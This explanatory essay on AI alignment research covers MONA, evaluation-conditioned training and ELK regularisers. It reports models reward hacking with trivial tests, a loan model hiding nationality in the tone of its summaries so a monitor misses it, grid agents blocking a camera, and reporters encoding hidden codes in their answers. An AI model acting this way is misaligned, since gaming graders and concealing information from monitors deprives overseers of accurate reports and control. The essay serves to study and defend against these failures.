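In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model graded the tests for validity and correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write trivial tests. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did much better on good tests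 that the researchers had held back. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they think this affected learning in subtle ways.

The second environment involved invented loan applications. The model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. By construction, the "correct" decision matched nationality every time but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, a model that ignored nationality could average at most

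0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet a monitor that read its summaries found almost no reference to nationality. The model had learned to write gloomier summaries for English applicants than for otherwise identical Welsh ones, and to use the tone when deciding. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA was unaffected by this change and scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

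The monitor may not have caused the model to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The experiment does show that a model can learn to pass information between steps in a form its overseer doesn't recognise.

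The third environment was closest to the SmartVault. An agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Each box earned a reward of 1, so the agent could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. Agents learned this trick with ordinary reinforcement learning but not with MONA. Training with MONA also taught an agent that always blocked the camera to push in a single box and stop.

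In this environment, the overseer's approval came from a calculation based on the intended behaviour. Random errors in the approval made the task harder to learn, though the researchers could still find settings that gave good performance without tampering. A real overseer may make systematic errors, which a model can learn to exploit.

The language-model tests also had only two steps, the minimum for a scheme of this kind. A further test, in which two models bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive because there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent. The researchers had expected ordinary reinforcement learning to produce collusion, but the models only experimented with it and then returned to honest bidding.

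### What short-sighted training costs

A model trained with MONA almost always earns less measured reward than one trained to maximise total reward. This can be an advantage when the measure is faulty, as in the programming test, but it's a loss when the measure is sound. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who thought the move was a mistake couldn't have trained a model to play it by approving moves before seeing their results.

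The method can do more than copy the overseer, however. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if r_A correctly gives the value of letting an expert take over after the current action, the resulting policy earns at least as much as the expert. The model improves on the expert's choice at every step, and the gains can accumulate. They also prove that approval based on the best possible policy leads MONA to that policy. But "best" here means earning the most measured reward, so if blocking the camera earns the most, perfect approval of this kind would favour blocking it.

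A developer can also compromise by counting only the rewards from the next few steps. On the grid, looking further ahead tended to improve performance but led to more tampering. When the trick required more boxes, the agent could safely look further ahead. However, a developer doesn't know in advance how many steps the simplest trick will take. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA mainly for systems whose plans people can no longer follow. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

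### How outcomes come back in

MONA depends on the overseer approving a step because it looks useful, without seeing where it leads, even though trying a step is often the easiest way to judge it. In a further test with the loan applications, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the result as approval for the summary. The model being trained no longer had any later reward to aim for, but the multi-step scheme returned. The model learned to slant its summaries so that the fixed copy would carry out the second step, deciding by nationality.

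The same thing can happen without anyone running the plan. If the overseer asks a prediction market how well a step will turn out, traders may notice the hidden signal in a summary, correctly predict a high reward and bid accordingly. The overseer then approves a trick that only the traders have understood. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be best for the overseer to predict an action's usefulness without seeing what the model does next. Asking only whether the action would help the overseer finish the task personally is safer still, but it rules out many good plans.

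Many process reward models would fail this requirement. To avoid paying people for labels, developers estimate the quality of a step by continuing from it many times and counting how often the final answer is right. *PRO-Step* names OmegaPRM and Math-Shepherd as examples of automated labelling. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that in tasks where a model acts in the world, it is often unclear whether an individual action is correct, so developers have to estimate its value from eventual outcomes. These tasks also give a model the most chances to tamper with later judgements. A grader trained on such estimates appears to supervise the process, but it can reward the first step of a trick because the trick works.

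### Steps that only look good

An overseer who avoids all of this can still misjudge a single step. In the programming environment, a program could pass the tests by recognising each expected input and returning the listed answer, which requires no preparation at an earlier step. A chatbot likewise needs only one reply to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Training will reinforce such steps whenever they score higher than the good ones, just as an approval-directed agent would choose them. If a recording of the diamond already exists for some innocent reason, playing it to the camera takes only one step, and MONA will reinforce that step.

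Smaller steps are usually easier to judge, so Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. They also recommend combining MONA with methods that strengthen the overseer, such as a debate-style critic. But even a short action by a strongly superhuman model might have effects that nobody can foresee, and the researchers don't know how short the steps would have to be.

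MONA does not help with the basic problem of the reporter. A reporter that answers "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" takes one step and receives one reward. MONA has no later rewards to remove, so its objective is the same as the ordinary one. If the evaluator believes the looped video, "Yes" gets the most approval with or without MONA.

### When the steps are written reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. A developer who grades this text may therefore not be grading the actual process. The loan summaries listed sensible considerations such as income, debts and education, but didn't reveal that nationality determined the outcome. A grader that checked each point for accuracy could have approved them all.

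Training against a monitor of written reasoning can also make the reasoning less informative, because the model may learn to leave out whatever the monitor penalises while continuing to act on it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for reinforcement learning, including that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, its step-by-step written reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. But graders had scored the chain of thought in some of the training of OpenAI's recent models, according to a disclosure by the company that Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses.

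The recommendation to keep a model's private reasoning out of the reward, so that it remains useful for monitoring, conflicts with process supervision if the graded steps are that reasoning. A developer could avoid the conflict by grading only actions, such as changes to a program or commands sent to a camera. The evaluator must then either judge each action without seeing the model's reasoning or rely on an explanation written for the evaluator, which gives the model another chance to say what the evaluator wants to hear.

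### Effects on the six policies

Grading steps works against a plain simulator only where the grader knows better than the evaluator being simulated. For example, a plain simulator of someone who reads only the final answer can lose marks for a faulty line. A plain simulator of the step grader loses none, and neither does a best-inference or assisted-evaluator simulator that correctly predicts the grader's verdict. A check-passing simulator can treat each step's grade as another check to pass. A switching policy can translate at the steps the grader understands and simulate the grader at the others. Rewarding one step at a time doesn't prevent any of this, because each of these policies can go wrong within a single step.

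MONA largely prevents the multi-step schemes of the approval-seeking policy, as long as approval doesn't depend on outcomes. It removes the incentive for these schemes but doesn't make them impossible. If recording the video and locking the skylight both scored 0.6, training with MONA wouldn't favor either. Farquhar and colleagues expect hidden schemes to have extra drawbacks that would usually lead training to disfavor them, but a model might still, by chance, take a first step that also looks good. It might also have a goal from earlier training and pursue it over many steps without being rewarded for doing so.

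## Telling the model how good each evaluator is

A model that predicts its evaluator may still be useful if the developer can choose which evaluator it predicts. The developer collects judgements from increasingly good evaluators, H(1) to H(N), and tags each training example with the evaluator who judged it. For the SmartVault, H(1) might be someone who watches the video once, H(2) someone who studies it for a day, and H(3) someone who studies it for a week with several AI assistants. The model learns what each evaluator would approve. After training, the developer asks for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve, even though no such evaluator labelled any of the data.

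In an early project, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) used tags for a more modest purpose, to predict people's careful judgements without collecting many of them. They asked more than 800 people to judge political statements or compare quantities such as the weight of a blue whale and 50,000 kg. Each person gave a probability at three deadlines, which for the quantities came 15, 75 and 255 seconds after the question appeared. Algorithms then used judgements from all three deadlines to predict the slowest ones. The researchers did not have the algorithms predict what a person with unlimited time would say. They considered the dataset a poor test because the slow judgements differed less from the fast ones than they had hoped.

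One of their comparisons still shows that knowing the truth helped to predict people's responses only when combined with knowing how far people fall short of it. On the quantities, always predicting 50% gave a mean squared error of 0.138. Predicting that everyone would be certain of the right answer did worse, at 0.216, because people were often unsure or wrong. Predicting how people typically respond when a given answer is right gave 0.111. The hope is that the tags will lead a model to learn the truth separately from how people fall short of it, so that a developer can later ask for the truth alone.

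### Two ways the sequence can go wrong

Several entrants in the 2022 prize contest proposed versions of this defence. The Alignment Research Center compared them to "Turning reflection up to 11", an idea that Evans, in *Predicting Slow Judgment*, attributes to Christiano.

Suppose first that the developer leaves out the tags and hopes that a model trained on increasingly good judgements will extrapolate to the truth. The model might instead learn some H(M) with M greater than N, an evaluator better than any in training but still fallible. If N is 3, it might learn an H(5) who knows every published way to hack a camera but doesn't know about the transistor effect. In the cases that worry ARC, simulating H(5) is simpler and faster than translating, and nothing in the training favours the translator.

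Tags rule out this simulator because the model must now predict each evaluator's mistakes. H(1) accepts a looped video that H(5) would reject, so a model that always answers as H(5) mispredicts the labels tagged 1. If there are 1,000 such labels and each adds 5 bits to the loss, as in the earlier calculations, the model's loss is 5,000 bits higher than that of a model that reads the tags. But the direct translator's loss is higher by the same 5,000 bits. The policy that fits best takes the tag n and predicts H(n), mistakes included. The developer therefore no longer expects training to produce a translator, and hopes that the learned rule will behave like one when the tag describes an ideal evaluator.

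Whether it does depends on how the rule works, and two different rules could fit every label. One might start from what the predictor knows and leave out whatever evaluator n would have missed, so that it leaves out less as n rises and nothing for an ideal evaluator. The other might model how the developers produced the data. Given the tag 3, the predictor would then infer that the labels came from people with a week and AI assistants, and predict what such people conclude.

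ARC thinks the simplest rule is likely to be the one that models how the data was produced, and that this rule will behave badly for any tag that could never have arisen or would most likely have arisen by accident. For example, if the developer asks for H(1,000), the most likely explanation for that tag may be a typo in a batch from H(3). The best prediction would then be H(3)'s answer, which is that the diamond is safe.

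### Evaluation-Conditioned Training

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on language models by describing the evaluator in each prompt instead of giving only an index. The paper argues that describing feedback accurately is easier than giving feedback that accurately reflects what one wants. For example, a developer may be unable to stop raters from rewarding flattery, but can still write down that they reward it. The method targets systematic errors like this because the weak-to-strong experiments suggest that a model may correct some of its teacher's other errors without help.

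In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, saw a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer, which was wrong about half the time. The model had to say whether the answer was correct. A suggestibility score s set how much a simulated evaluator rewarded agreement:

| Model's reply | Reward if the user is wrong | Reward if the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | 1 | 0 |
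| "Correct" | s | max(1, s) |

During training, s varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt gave it as a percentage of 1.5, so the labels ran from 33% to 100%. After training, Harris and colleagues set the label to 0%, which describes an evaluator who gives nothing for agreeing with a mistake.

The average value of s in training is 1. When the user is wrong, a model that can't see s therefore earns 1 on average whether it agrees or objects, so it loses nothing by calling every answer correct. A model that can see s should object when s is below 1 and agree when it is above, which earns an average of

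0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.25 = 1.125

In the other experiment, on political writing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to 3,240 pairs of prompts on opposing sides of an issue, under four editorial profiles from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Under a progressive profile it gave progressive prompts strong responses and conservative prompts weak ones, and under a conservative profile it did the reverse. Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these responses, each with a label describing its profile. They then switched to an "unbiased" label that had never appeared in training, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded whether the model treated both sides of 1,350 new pairs alike.

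Each experiment had two comparison models, one trained without labels and one trained with shuffled labels, which looked the same as correct labels but had no connection to the evaluator who supplied the feedback. If extra text in the prompt were enough to improve behaviour, shuffled labels would work as well as correct ones.

| Model | False agreement on sums | Accuracy on sums | Even-handedness in political writing |
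|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 47.4% | 52.6% | 82.0% |
| Trained without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% | 49.8% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% | 49.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% | 64.8% |

The false agreement figure appears to be a share of all replies, since the two figures for the original model add up to 100%. About half the users were wrong, so that model was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Correct labels roughly halved false agreement on average, but the effect varied widely across nine training runs that differed only in their random choices. Six learned to follow the label, and three kept agreeing with users. If false agreement stayed near 47% in those three, it averaged about 9% in the other six.

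The results also depended on careful tuning. *Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training*, an earlier forum post on the project, lists several adjustments that the arithmetic experiment needed, including bold type for the label and a large bonus for varied replies. Without them, the model tended to ignore the label. In the later paper, Harris and colleagues also chose which version of the model to keep by testing versions at s = 0.25, a level they had excluded from training. A developer without a strict evaluator couldn't have run that test.

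The shuffled labels show that the correct pairing mattered. They are a weaker substitute for ordinary prompting, because training on random labels teaches a model to ignore them. In the arithmetic experiment, Harris and colleagues also gave the labels to the model trained without them, and it agreed with wrong answers at a high rate whichever label it saw. In the political experiment, the grader came from the same family as the model that wrote the training responses, and may have favoured that model's style. Harris and colleagues treat those results as evidence only of the direction of the effect. Both experiments used small models that gave a single reply to each prompt.

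### Whether the experiments test the objection

ARC's objection concerns an evaluator who knows something that no evaluator in training knew, and the arithmetic experiment has no such evaluator. Changing s alters how much the evaluator rewards agreement, but the reward always depends on the correct sum. Honesty already earns the most reward whenever s is below 1, so examples labelled 33% to 67% reward exactly the behaviour that the developer wants at 0%. At 0%, a model only has to keep doing what it did at 40%. A developer could have got the same training signal by discarding every example labelled above 67%, which is the filtering defence.

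The forum post concedes much of this. It says that a setting where behaviour keeps improving beyond the training range would make a better case against simply training on the strongest part of the data. It also reports that, in the pilot, false agreement rose slightly as the label approached 0%, perhaps because such labels were too far from those in training. ARC's argument predicts trouble with unfamiliar labels, but a small rise in one pilot is weak evidence for it.

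The "unbiased" label requires somewhat more of the model, since every training response was slanted. But "unbiased" falls between the moderate progressive and the moderate conservative on the political spectrum, and the model had learned what the word means long before this experiment. It scored 82.0% before training on slanted text. Training without labels lowered that score by 32.2 percentage points, and correct labels prevented 15.0 points of the drop, a little under half. This is useful to a developer who has only biased data, but it shows a model keeping an ability it had already displayed.

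A commenter on the forum post made a similar criticism of the pilot. The reply was that any demonstration has to pretend that the experimenters lack the knowledge they use to grade it. This is true, but a more demanding test is possible. For example, experimenters could train a model on verdicts about computer programs from evaluators who notice one, two or three kinds of bug, and then ask it for the verdict of someone who notices every kind. The test programs would contain a fourth kind that the model can recognise but that all the training evaluators missed. A model that predicts the best of those evaluators would approve these programs, while one that had learned to separate the truth from the evaluators' mistakes would report the bug. The forum post describes a partly similar plan, in which AI models of different sizes or thinking budgets evaluate code.

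The model could pass that test by imitating programmers who know about the fourth kind of bug, but it would have nobody to imitate for the transistor effect, so even a pass would leave some doubt.

### Whether the model believes the label

A model might also doubt that the ideal evaluator exists. Harris and colleagues distinguish two ways the model can use a label. It can use the label to look up the evaluation that actually takes place, or treat it as information in its own right. They expect at least some of the second use, because a label already counts as information if it makes the model surer of some detail of the evaluation. They also expect the model to lean towards whichever use is more available in a given case, so it should take even hypothetical evaluators seriously. They remain uncertain about this failure and say it deserves more attention.

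Their argument seems strongest when the model knows little about its evaluators. A more capable model may know which people and tools its developer has, and be fairly sure that none of them can detect tampering with transistors. A label describing an evaluator as able to detect all tampering would then look false to the model, even if all the labels it had seen before were true.

Labels can also be inaccurate during training. If a developer labels an evaluator "checks every line" when it only skims programs, the model learns that the phrase means skimming. When the developer later uses that label, the model will give a worse answer than the developer intended. Harris and colleagues accept that a model may learn such errors, but argue that the method only has to improve on ordinary training to be worth using.

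Even when the labels are accurate, the training rewards the model for exploiting an evaluator whenever the label describes a weak one. In the arithmetic experiment, false agreement rose as the labels described more suggestible evaluators. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method, which adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, such as a request for code that works only on the given test cases, so that the model is less likely to behave that way unasked. But *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) warns that restoring the request or a paraphrase of it can bring the behaviour back, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that some inoculated models misbehave even under a harmless system prompt. Evaluator labels could have the same weakness. For example, if a jeweller tells the SmartVault's reporter that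 he is no expert and will believe whatever it says, his statement is close to a paraphrase of the label for a suggestible evaluator.

### What the tags change for each policy

Tags let the developer avoid getting a model that only simulates a known weak evaluator. A model that has learned to use the tags will copy H(1) when the tag is 1, and the developer can use a different tag. Even without any extrapolation, asking for H(N) gets the judgement of the best evaluator in training on questions that only weaker evaluators labelled. This is roughly what Evans and colleagues wanted, and it may be the most dependable use of the method.

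The method does, however, train the model to simulate an imagined better evaluator. If that evaluator is a person who reasons perfectly with familiar concepts, the model becomes the best-inference simulator. If it is a person with unlimited help from the AI assistants seen in training, the model becomes the assisted-evaluator simulator. Both answer that the diamond is safe after the transistor theft. A developer could try to exclude them by describing the ideal evaluator as someone who has all of the predictor's information. The direct translator would give the right answer to that request, but no training example shows the model how to produce it.

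Labels put no special pressure on the check-passing simulator, which can treat the checks as part of the evaluator it has to satisfy. They encourage switching, because the model must behave differently for different evaluators and the developer only hopes that the ideal label selects translation. They also give an approval-seeking policy practice at working out how easily each evaluator is fooled. Such a policy has an incentive to follow the ideal label only while it predicts that an evaluator that good will check the answer, and in deployment it may find better evidence than the label about who is checking.

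## Penalising complexity, computation and access to the observations

Whether or not a developer labels the evaluators, the training loss depends only on the model's answers. Two reporters that give the same answers to every training question therefore have the same loss, even if they compute those answers differently. Friedl and colleagues proved that no training strategy based only on answers is certain to produce an honest model. But a developer can also look at how a reporter computes its answers. The direct translator looks up the diamond in the predictor's state, while the evaluator simulator reasons about the video as a person would. If one computation uses more parameters, takes more time or reads different parts of the predictor, a penalty can separate the two reporters even when their training answers are the same.

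Christiano and colleagues add such a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = answer loss + λ × R(q, z, θ)

In this formula, q is the question, z is the predictor's state, θ stands for the reporter's parameters, R is the penalty (the regulariser), and λ is the penalty's weight. In their illustrative code, λ is 0.1. If every label is right, the translator and the simulator have the same answer loss, so training should favour whichever has the smaller R. The size of λ doesn't affect that choice, but it matters when some labels are wrong or when a reporter could lower its penalty by answering slightly less well.

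### Penalising complexity

A simulator has to contain a person's entire picture of the world, including all the relationships between concepts, whereas a translator only has to encode how the predictor represents each concept. This suggests penalising complexity, for example by making R the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters.

The counterexample is a very large predictor, whose translation rules may become longer than the whole human model. Suppose humans think in terms of solid objects and want to know how many people are in a room. A predictor that represents the world as molecules needs longer translation rules than one that represents it as solid objects, and one that uses atoms or fields may need longer rules still. Christiano and colleagues don't find this example realistic, but they think other mismatches could have the same effect.

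Suppose, for illustration, that the simulator takes 1,000,000 bits to describe, whatever the predictor, and the translator takes 10 bits for each of the predictor's variables. The preference then flips at 100,000 variables, where the two descriptions are equally long.

| Variables in the predictor | Translator | Simulator | Shorter reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Translator |
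| 100,000 | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Neither |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Simulator |

The penalty favours the translator if the predictor has fewer than 100,000 variables, but favours the simulator if it has more. A developer could raise this limit by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is. The translator would then need rules for only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need the whole human model. If this reduced the translator's length to 0.1 bits per variable, the limit would rise to 10 million variables.

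The simulator can become shorter than the translator even if its length also grows with the predictor, as long as it grows more slowly than the translator's. In the Game of Life, a translator has to store the pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length is proportional to the number of cells. A simulator needs only the rules for how the objects behave, which Christiano and colleagues expect to grow more slowly. If the simulator took 10,000 bits times the square root of the number of cells, and the translator took 10 bits per cell, the simulator would be shorter above a million cells.

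Simulating people becomes the shorter option for much smaller predictors if the system already contains a model of people. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, a set of working notes that the 2021 report superseded, considers a system that needs this model to answer at all, so simulating people takes very few extra bits. If it took only 2,000 extra bits, simulation would be the shorter option for any predictor with more than 200 variables.

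Translation rules are short for small predictors, so some entrants in the 2022 contest proposed starting with a small predictor, training a series of gradually larger ones, and penalising only the change from each reporter to the next. In the example, adding 1,000 variables requires 10,000 bits of new translation rules, while switching to simulation requires 1,000,000. The Alignment Research Center responded with a counterexample in which the predictor acquires a second way of modelling the world, as when a predictor for the Game of Life begins to track moving objects as well as cells. Even if the new model has little influence at first, translating it takes a new set of rules, and simulation may be shorter. Training could then produce a reporter that translates from the old model and simulates people where the predictor uses the new one.

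### Penalising computation time

Looking up the diamond also seems faster than reasoning through a whole human model, so a developer might penalise the time a reporter takes. But a large predictor can again reverse the advantage. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with 10¹³ variables, where answering almost any question might mean examining a great many of them. If the translator takes one step per variable and the simulator always takes 20 million steps, the translator is faster only when the predictor has fewer than 20 million variables.

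But a simulator may need more and more time to match the translator's accuracy as predictors improve. Perfect inference is impossibly slow for some problems, such as working out the contents of an encrypted message, so a simulator has to approximate, and its answers may improve the longer it reasons. The translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. If the simulator needed three steps for each of the predictor's variables, the translator would be three times as fast at every size, and a penalty on computation time would always favour the translator.

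This depends on the training questions. If a modest amount of reasoning in the human model is enough to answer all of them, the simulator's time is fixed. Harder questions help only if the translator can still answer them, and both reporters might fail on an encrypted message. Translation must also save more time than any shortcut available to the simulator. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a clever dataset would meet all these conditions, and they found this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones.

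*Musings on the Speed Prior*, a reply to this part of the report, is more sceptical. If a developer penalises only time, the reporter that scores best is a table of the training answers, which is fast but useless on new questions. Penalising length as well rules out the table, but it may also restore the simulator's advantage.

To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose the predictor has a million variables and the training questions are hard enough that the simulator needs three million steps. The table takes 20 million bits and 1,000 steps, and each step counts as much as w bits.

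| Reporter | Combined penalty |
|---|---|
| Translator | 10,000,000 + 1,000,000 × w |
| Simulator | 1,000,000 + 3,000,000 × w |
| Table of training answers | 20,000,000 + 1,000 × w |

The translator has the lowest penalty only if w is between 4.5 and about 10. The simulator has the lowest penalty if w is smaller, and the table does if w is larger. If the translation rules took 20 million bits instead of 10 million, the translator wouldn't have the lowest penalty at any w, because the table would be just as short and far faster. A developer who can't measure these lengths wouldn't know which w to choose, or whether a suitable one existed. The post reports many extra penalties that help the translator more than the simulator, but none that worked without a simplicity penalty.

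Penalising computation can also favour reporters that generalise badly. The post describes a model that learns to predict balls bouncing inside a box. If the balls hit only their neighbours during training, the fastest model never checks for other collisions, and it fails once the balls mix. More varied training data would help, but a developer would have to know what kind of variety was missing.

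Another objection in the post concerns double descent, a pattern in which networks just large enough to fit their training data do worse on new data than smaller or larger ones. Choosing the smallest network that fits would therefore select the size that performs worst. But the post concedes that this argument applies to a network's total size, not its depth, which is the number of layers that must run in sequence. Networks with widely varying ratios of width to depth perform about equally well, so a penalty on depth might do little harm. A commenter added that double descent experiments vary the width, which leaves speed largely unchanged, so double descent is weak evidence against speed penalties in general. The post's author thinks that favouring speed would probably make systems safer overall, though perhaps less capable.

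### Penalising reliance on late-computed variables

A predictor that works through events in order computes the predicted video last. The translator can read off the diamond's position before then, while the simulator needs the video. Christiano and colleagues would let the reporter choose which of the predictor's activations to read, then penalise it for all the computation that produced them. They would also penalise the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the predictor's computation.

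Suppose the predictor uses one unit of computation for each minute of a one-hour video. A thief puts up a screen and takes the diamond in minute 10, and the screen tears in minute 50, revealing the theft. The translator can answer "No" after 10 units. The simulator has to compute whether the evaluator will ever notice, which takes at least 50 units.

The penalty fails when the predictor can work out what the evaluator will believe before it can work out what is true, as with the thief who rigs the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. If the rigging happens in minute 5 and the decision comes in minute 10, a reporter that answers "Yes" straight after the rigging saves 5 units. That answer is correct in a training case where the thief decides against the theft, so training rewards the shortcut, even though it gives the wrong answer when the thief steals the diamond.

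The penalty could still work if the shortcut never saved time in training, or if it gave enough wrong answers there to outweigh the saving. For instance, an operator could stage undetectable thefts and label them correctly. But the operator can only stage kinds of tampering they understand, and the shortcut might survive for others.

### Penalising reporters that work with many predictors

A translator is tailored to one particular predictor. It might check for the diamond by testing whether variable 38 equals variable 187, which would produce meaningless answers if another predictor used those variables for something else. A simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with, alongside a penalty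 for complexity.

The justification is that a detailed dictionary also reveals a lot about the language it translates. If the translator works with very few predictors, then knowing the translator leaves fewer bits to specify about the predictor. Suppose the predictor takes 5 million bits to describe, and consider the total for predictor and reporter together:

- translator: 5 million + 3 million for its rules − 2.8 million saved on the predictor = 5.2 million bits
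- simulator: 5 million + 1 million for the human model − 0.1 million saved = 5.9 million bits

The translator wins even though it is three times as long as the simulator. To estimate the saving in practice, the developer would search for a simpler predictor that still gives plausible answers with the same reporter. The search needs careful design, because the reporter could otherwise lower its penalty by making a simpler predictor hard to find.

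A simulator can also acquire this dependence artificially. It memorises what its own predictor looks like, checks a few variables at random before each question, and gives nonsensical answers if they don't match. It then works with only one predictor. Memorising the 5-million-bit predictor adds as many bits as it saves, so this simulator's total is 6 million bits and the translator's total is still lower.

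But a predictor may have a huge number of variables and still have a very short description. A low-level model of physics, for example, applies the same few laws to every atom. If the predictor takes only 50,000 bits to describe, a reporter can save at most those 50,000 bits. The translator's total is then at least 3 million bits, while the simulator that memorises its predictor needs about 1.05 million. So the penalty helps only when the predictor is complex enough for the translation rules to shorten its description substantially.

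A realistic predictor may well have that complexity, since it must also model how the room starts out and how the people in it think. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this makes the method work, because a simulator also accounts for the part of the predictor that concerns people, but they didn't consider the question completely settled. They saw significant promise in the penalty when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they thought was typical.

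### Rewarding informative answers

Other contest entries tried to reward behaviour that seemed unique to the translator. Suppose the diamond is safe in one situation and stolen in another, but the video looks the same in both. The translator answers differently in the two situations and the simulator doesn't, so a developer could reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's hidden state.

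ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses the hidden state as a source of random numbers. It might attribute the same flicker in the video to a loose cable in one case and a passing lorry in another, depending on digits unrelated to the cause. Every explanation fits the video, and the answers vary as much as the reward requires. If simulating people is much simpler than translating, it is still simpler with this random choice added.

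Rewarding useful variation is harder to game in this way. The developer trains another AI to use the reporter's answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations, and rewards the reporter if the answers help. In *ELK contest submission*, Krakovna, Varma and Kumar made the predictor itself depend on the reporter's output. A human simulator would then discard more of the system's information than a translator would, so the predictions should be less accurate.

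The answers can also carry a hidden code. If a reporter can phrase each of 100 answers in four ways without changing the meaning, the wording alone can carry 200 bits to the other AI. Developers can limit answers to "yes" and "no", and can penalise answers that contradict one another. But the reporter could still encode information in its answers to questions that the visible evidence doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Developers can leave out irrelevant questions like that one, but in the cases that matter most, the visible evidence also doesn't settle whether anyone has tampered with the camera, so the reporter might use its answer to that question as part of the code.

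It is unclear whether a reporter could do this efficiently while keeping all its answers consistent. ARC treated the harder kind of code as a substantial extra assumption and gave prizes to proposals that could fail only if it held.

Rewarding answers for being useful to a person doesn't avoid the problem. The simulator bases its answers on the whole predicted video, so they describe a world that behaves as the person expects and produces exactly that video. Someone trying to forecast the video might find this false account more useful than the truth.

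### Restricting what the reporter can read

Several entrants proposed limiting how many of the predictor's activations the reporter can use. If the reporter chooses which ones to read for each question, this limit also fails in the rigged camera example, because the reporter may need fewer activations to predict what the evaluator will believe than to determine what is true.

A developer could instead choose in advance which activations the translator may read for each question. But a predictor might store its knowledge as a list of statements in an internal language, with the fact about the diamond in a different place each time. A translator that could only read the chosen activations would often miss it.

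Removing activations at random doesn't help if the simulator needs fewer of them than the translator does. Suppose the translator needs 1,000 activations, the simulator needs 10, and each activation has a 99.9% chance of remaining available. The translator then has all the activations it needs about 37% of the time, and the simulator about 99% of the time. Removing more activations would hurt the translator first.

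Another proposal is to compress the predictor's state before passing it to the reporter. The compressed state should contain enough information to answer many questions but not enough to reconstruct the video. But the compressor could simulate the evaluator and store only the resulting beliefs, which may be shorter than the truth because they leave out everything the evaluator wouldn't understand. The reporter would then inherit all the evaluator's mistakes.

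ARC wasn't sure that such a compressor could run in a reasonable time, since the most obvious method would have to list every possible state of the world. It expected the best practical compressor to translate in some places and imitate people in others. The compression proposal is therefore somewhat stronger than the limits on activations, where the counterexamples need no such difficult computation.

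### Remaining hopes and missing tests

Christiano and colleagues remained optimistic even though none of the penalties they proposed works in the worst case. They thought that penalising computation time and late-computed variables gave translation a meaningful advantage. They had first expected the hard part to be finding any loss that favours the translator. However, several of their techniques seemed to handle the simplest counterexample, and they were no longer sure that a fundamental obstacle existed.

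Christiano and colleagues hope that a speed penalty could help even if it doesn't favour the translator over every bad reporter. It might lead to a bad reporter that contains a translator along with time-saving shortcuts, like the one that stops when the thief rigs the camera. Imitative generalisation could then learn the same parts in a form people can understand, which would let people keep the translator and discard the shortcuts. The researchers think there is a less than 50% chance of improving the penalties enough for this to work.

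One practical proposal is to train many reporters with different penalties and distrust any plan if even one of them reports tampering. If a reporter did well in training but raises an alarm that no person would raise, it is probably not simulating a person. This reasoning fails if the developer rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another.

No published experiment appears to have applied one of these penalties to a reporter on a real network and checked whether the reporter translates or simulates. The nearest evidence comes from linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a network's activations and are about as simple and fast as a reporter can be. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) describes an experiment in which Mallen and Belrose trained models to make systematic errors whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". A probe trained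 only on prompts without the name could recover the correct answers from the models' activations even when the name was present.

A very simple reporter was therefore enough to read out the truth in those models. But the experiment didn't compare different penalties, and the correct answers may have been much easier to extract than they would be from a predictor with unfamiliar concepts.

### How the penalties affect the six policies

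None of these penalties rules out any of the six policies in the worst case, but they can change which ones training is likely to produce. A complexity penalty disfavours the plain simulator when the predictor is small and favours it when the predictor is large. A time penalty may work better against the best-inference simulator, which has to do more reasoning, if the training questions are hard enough to require that reasoning.

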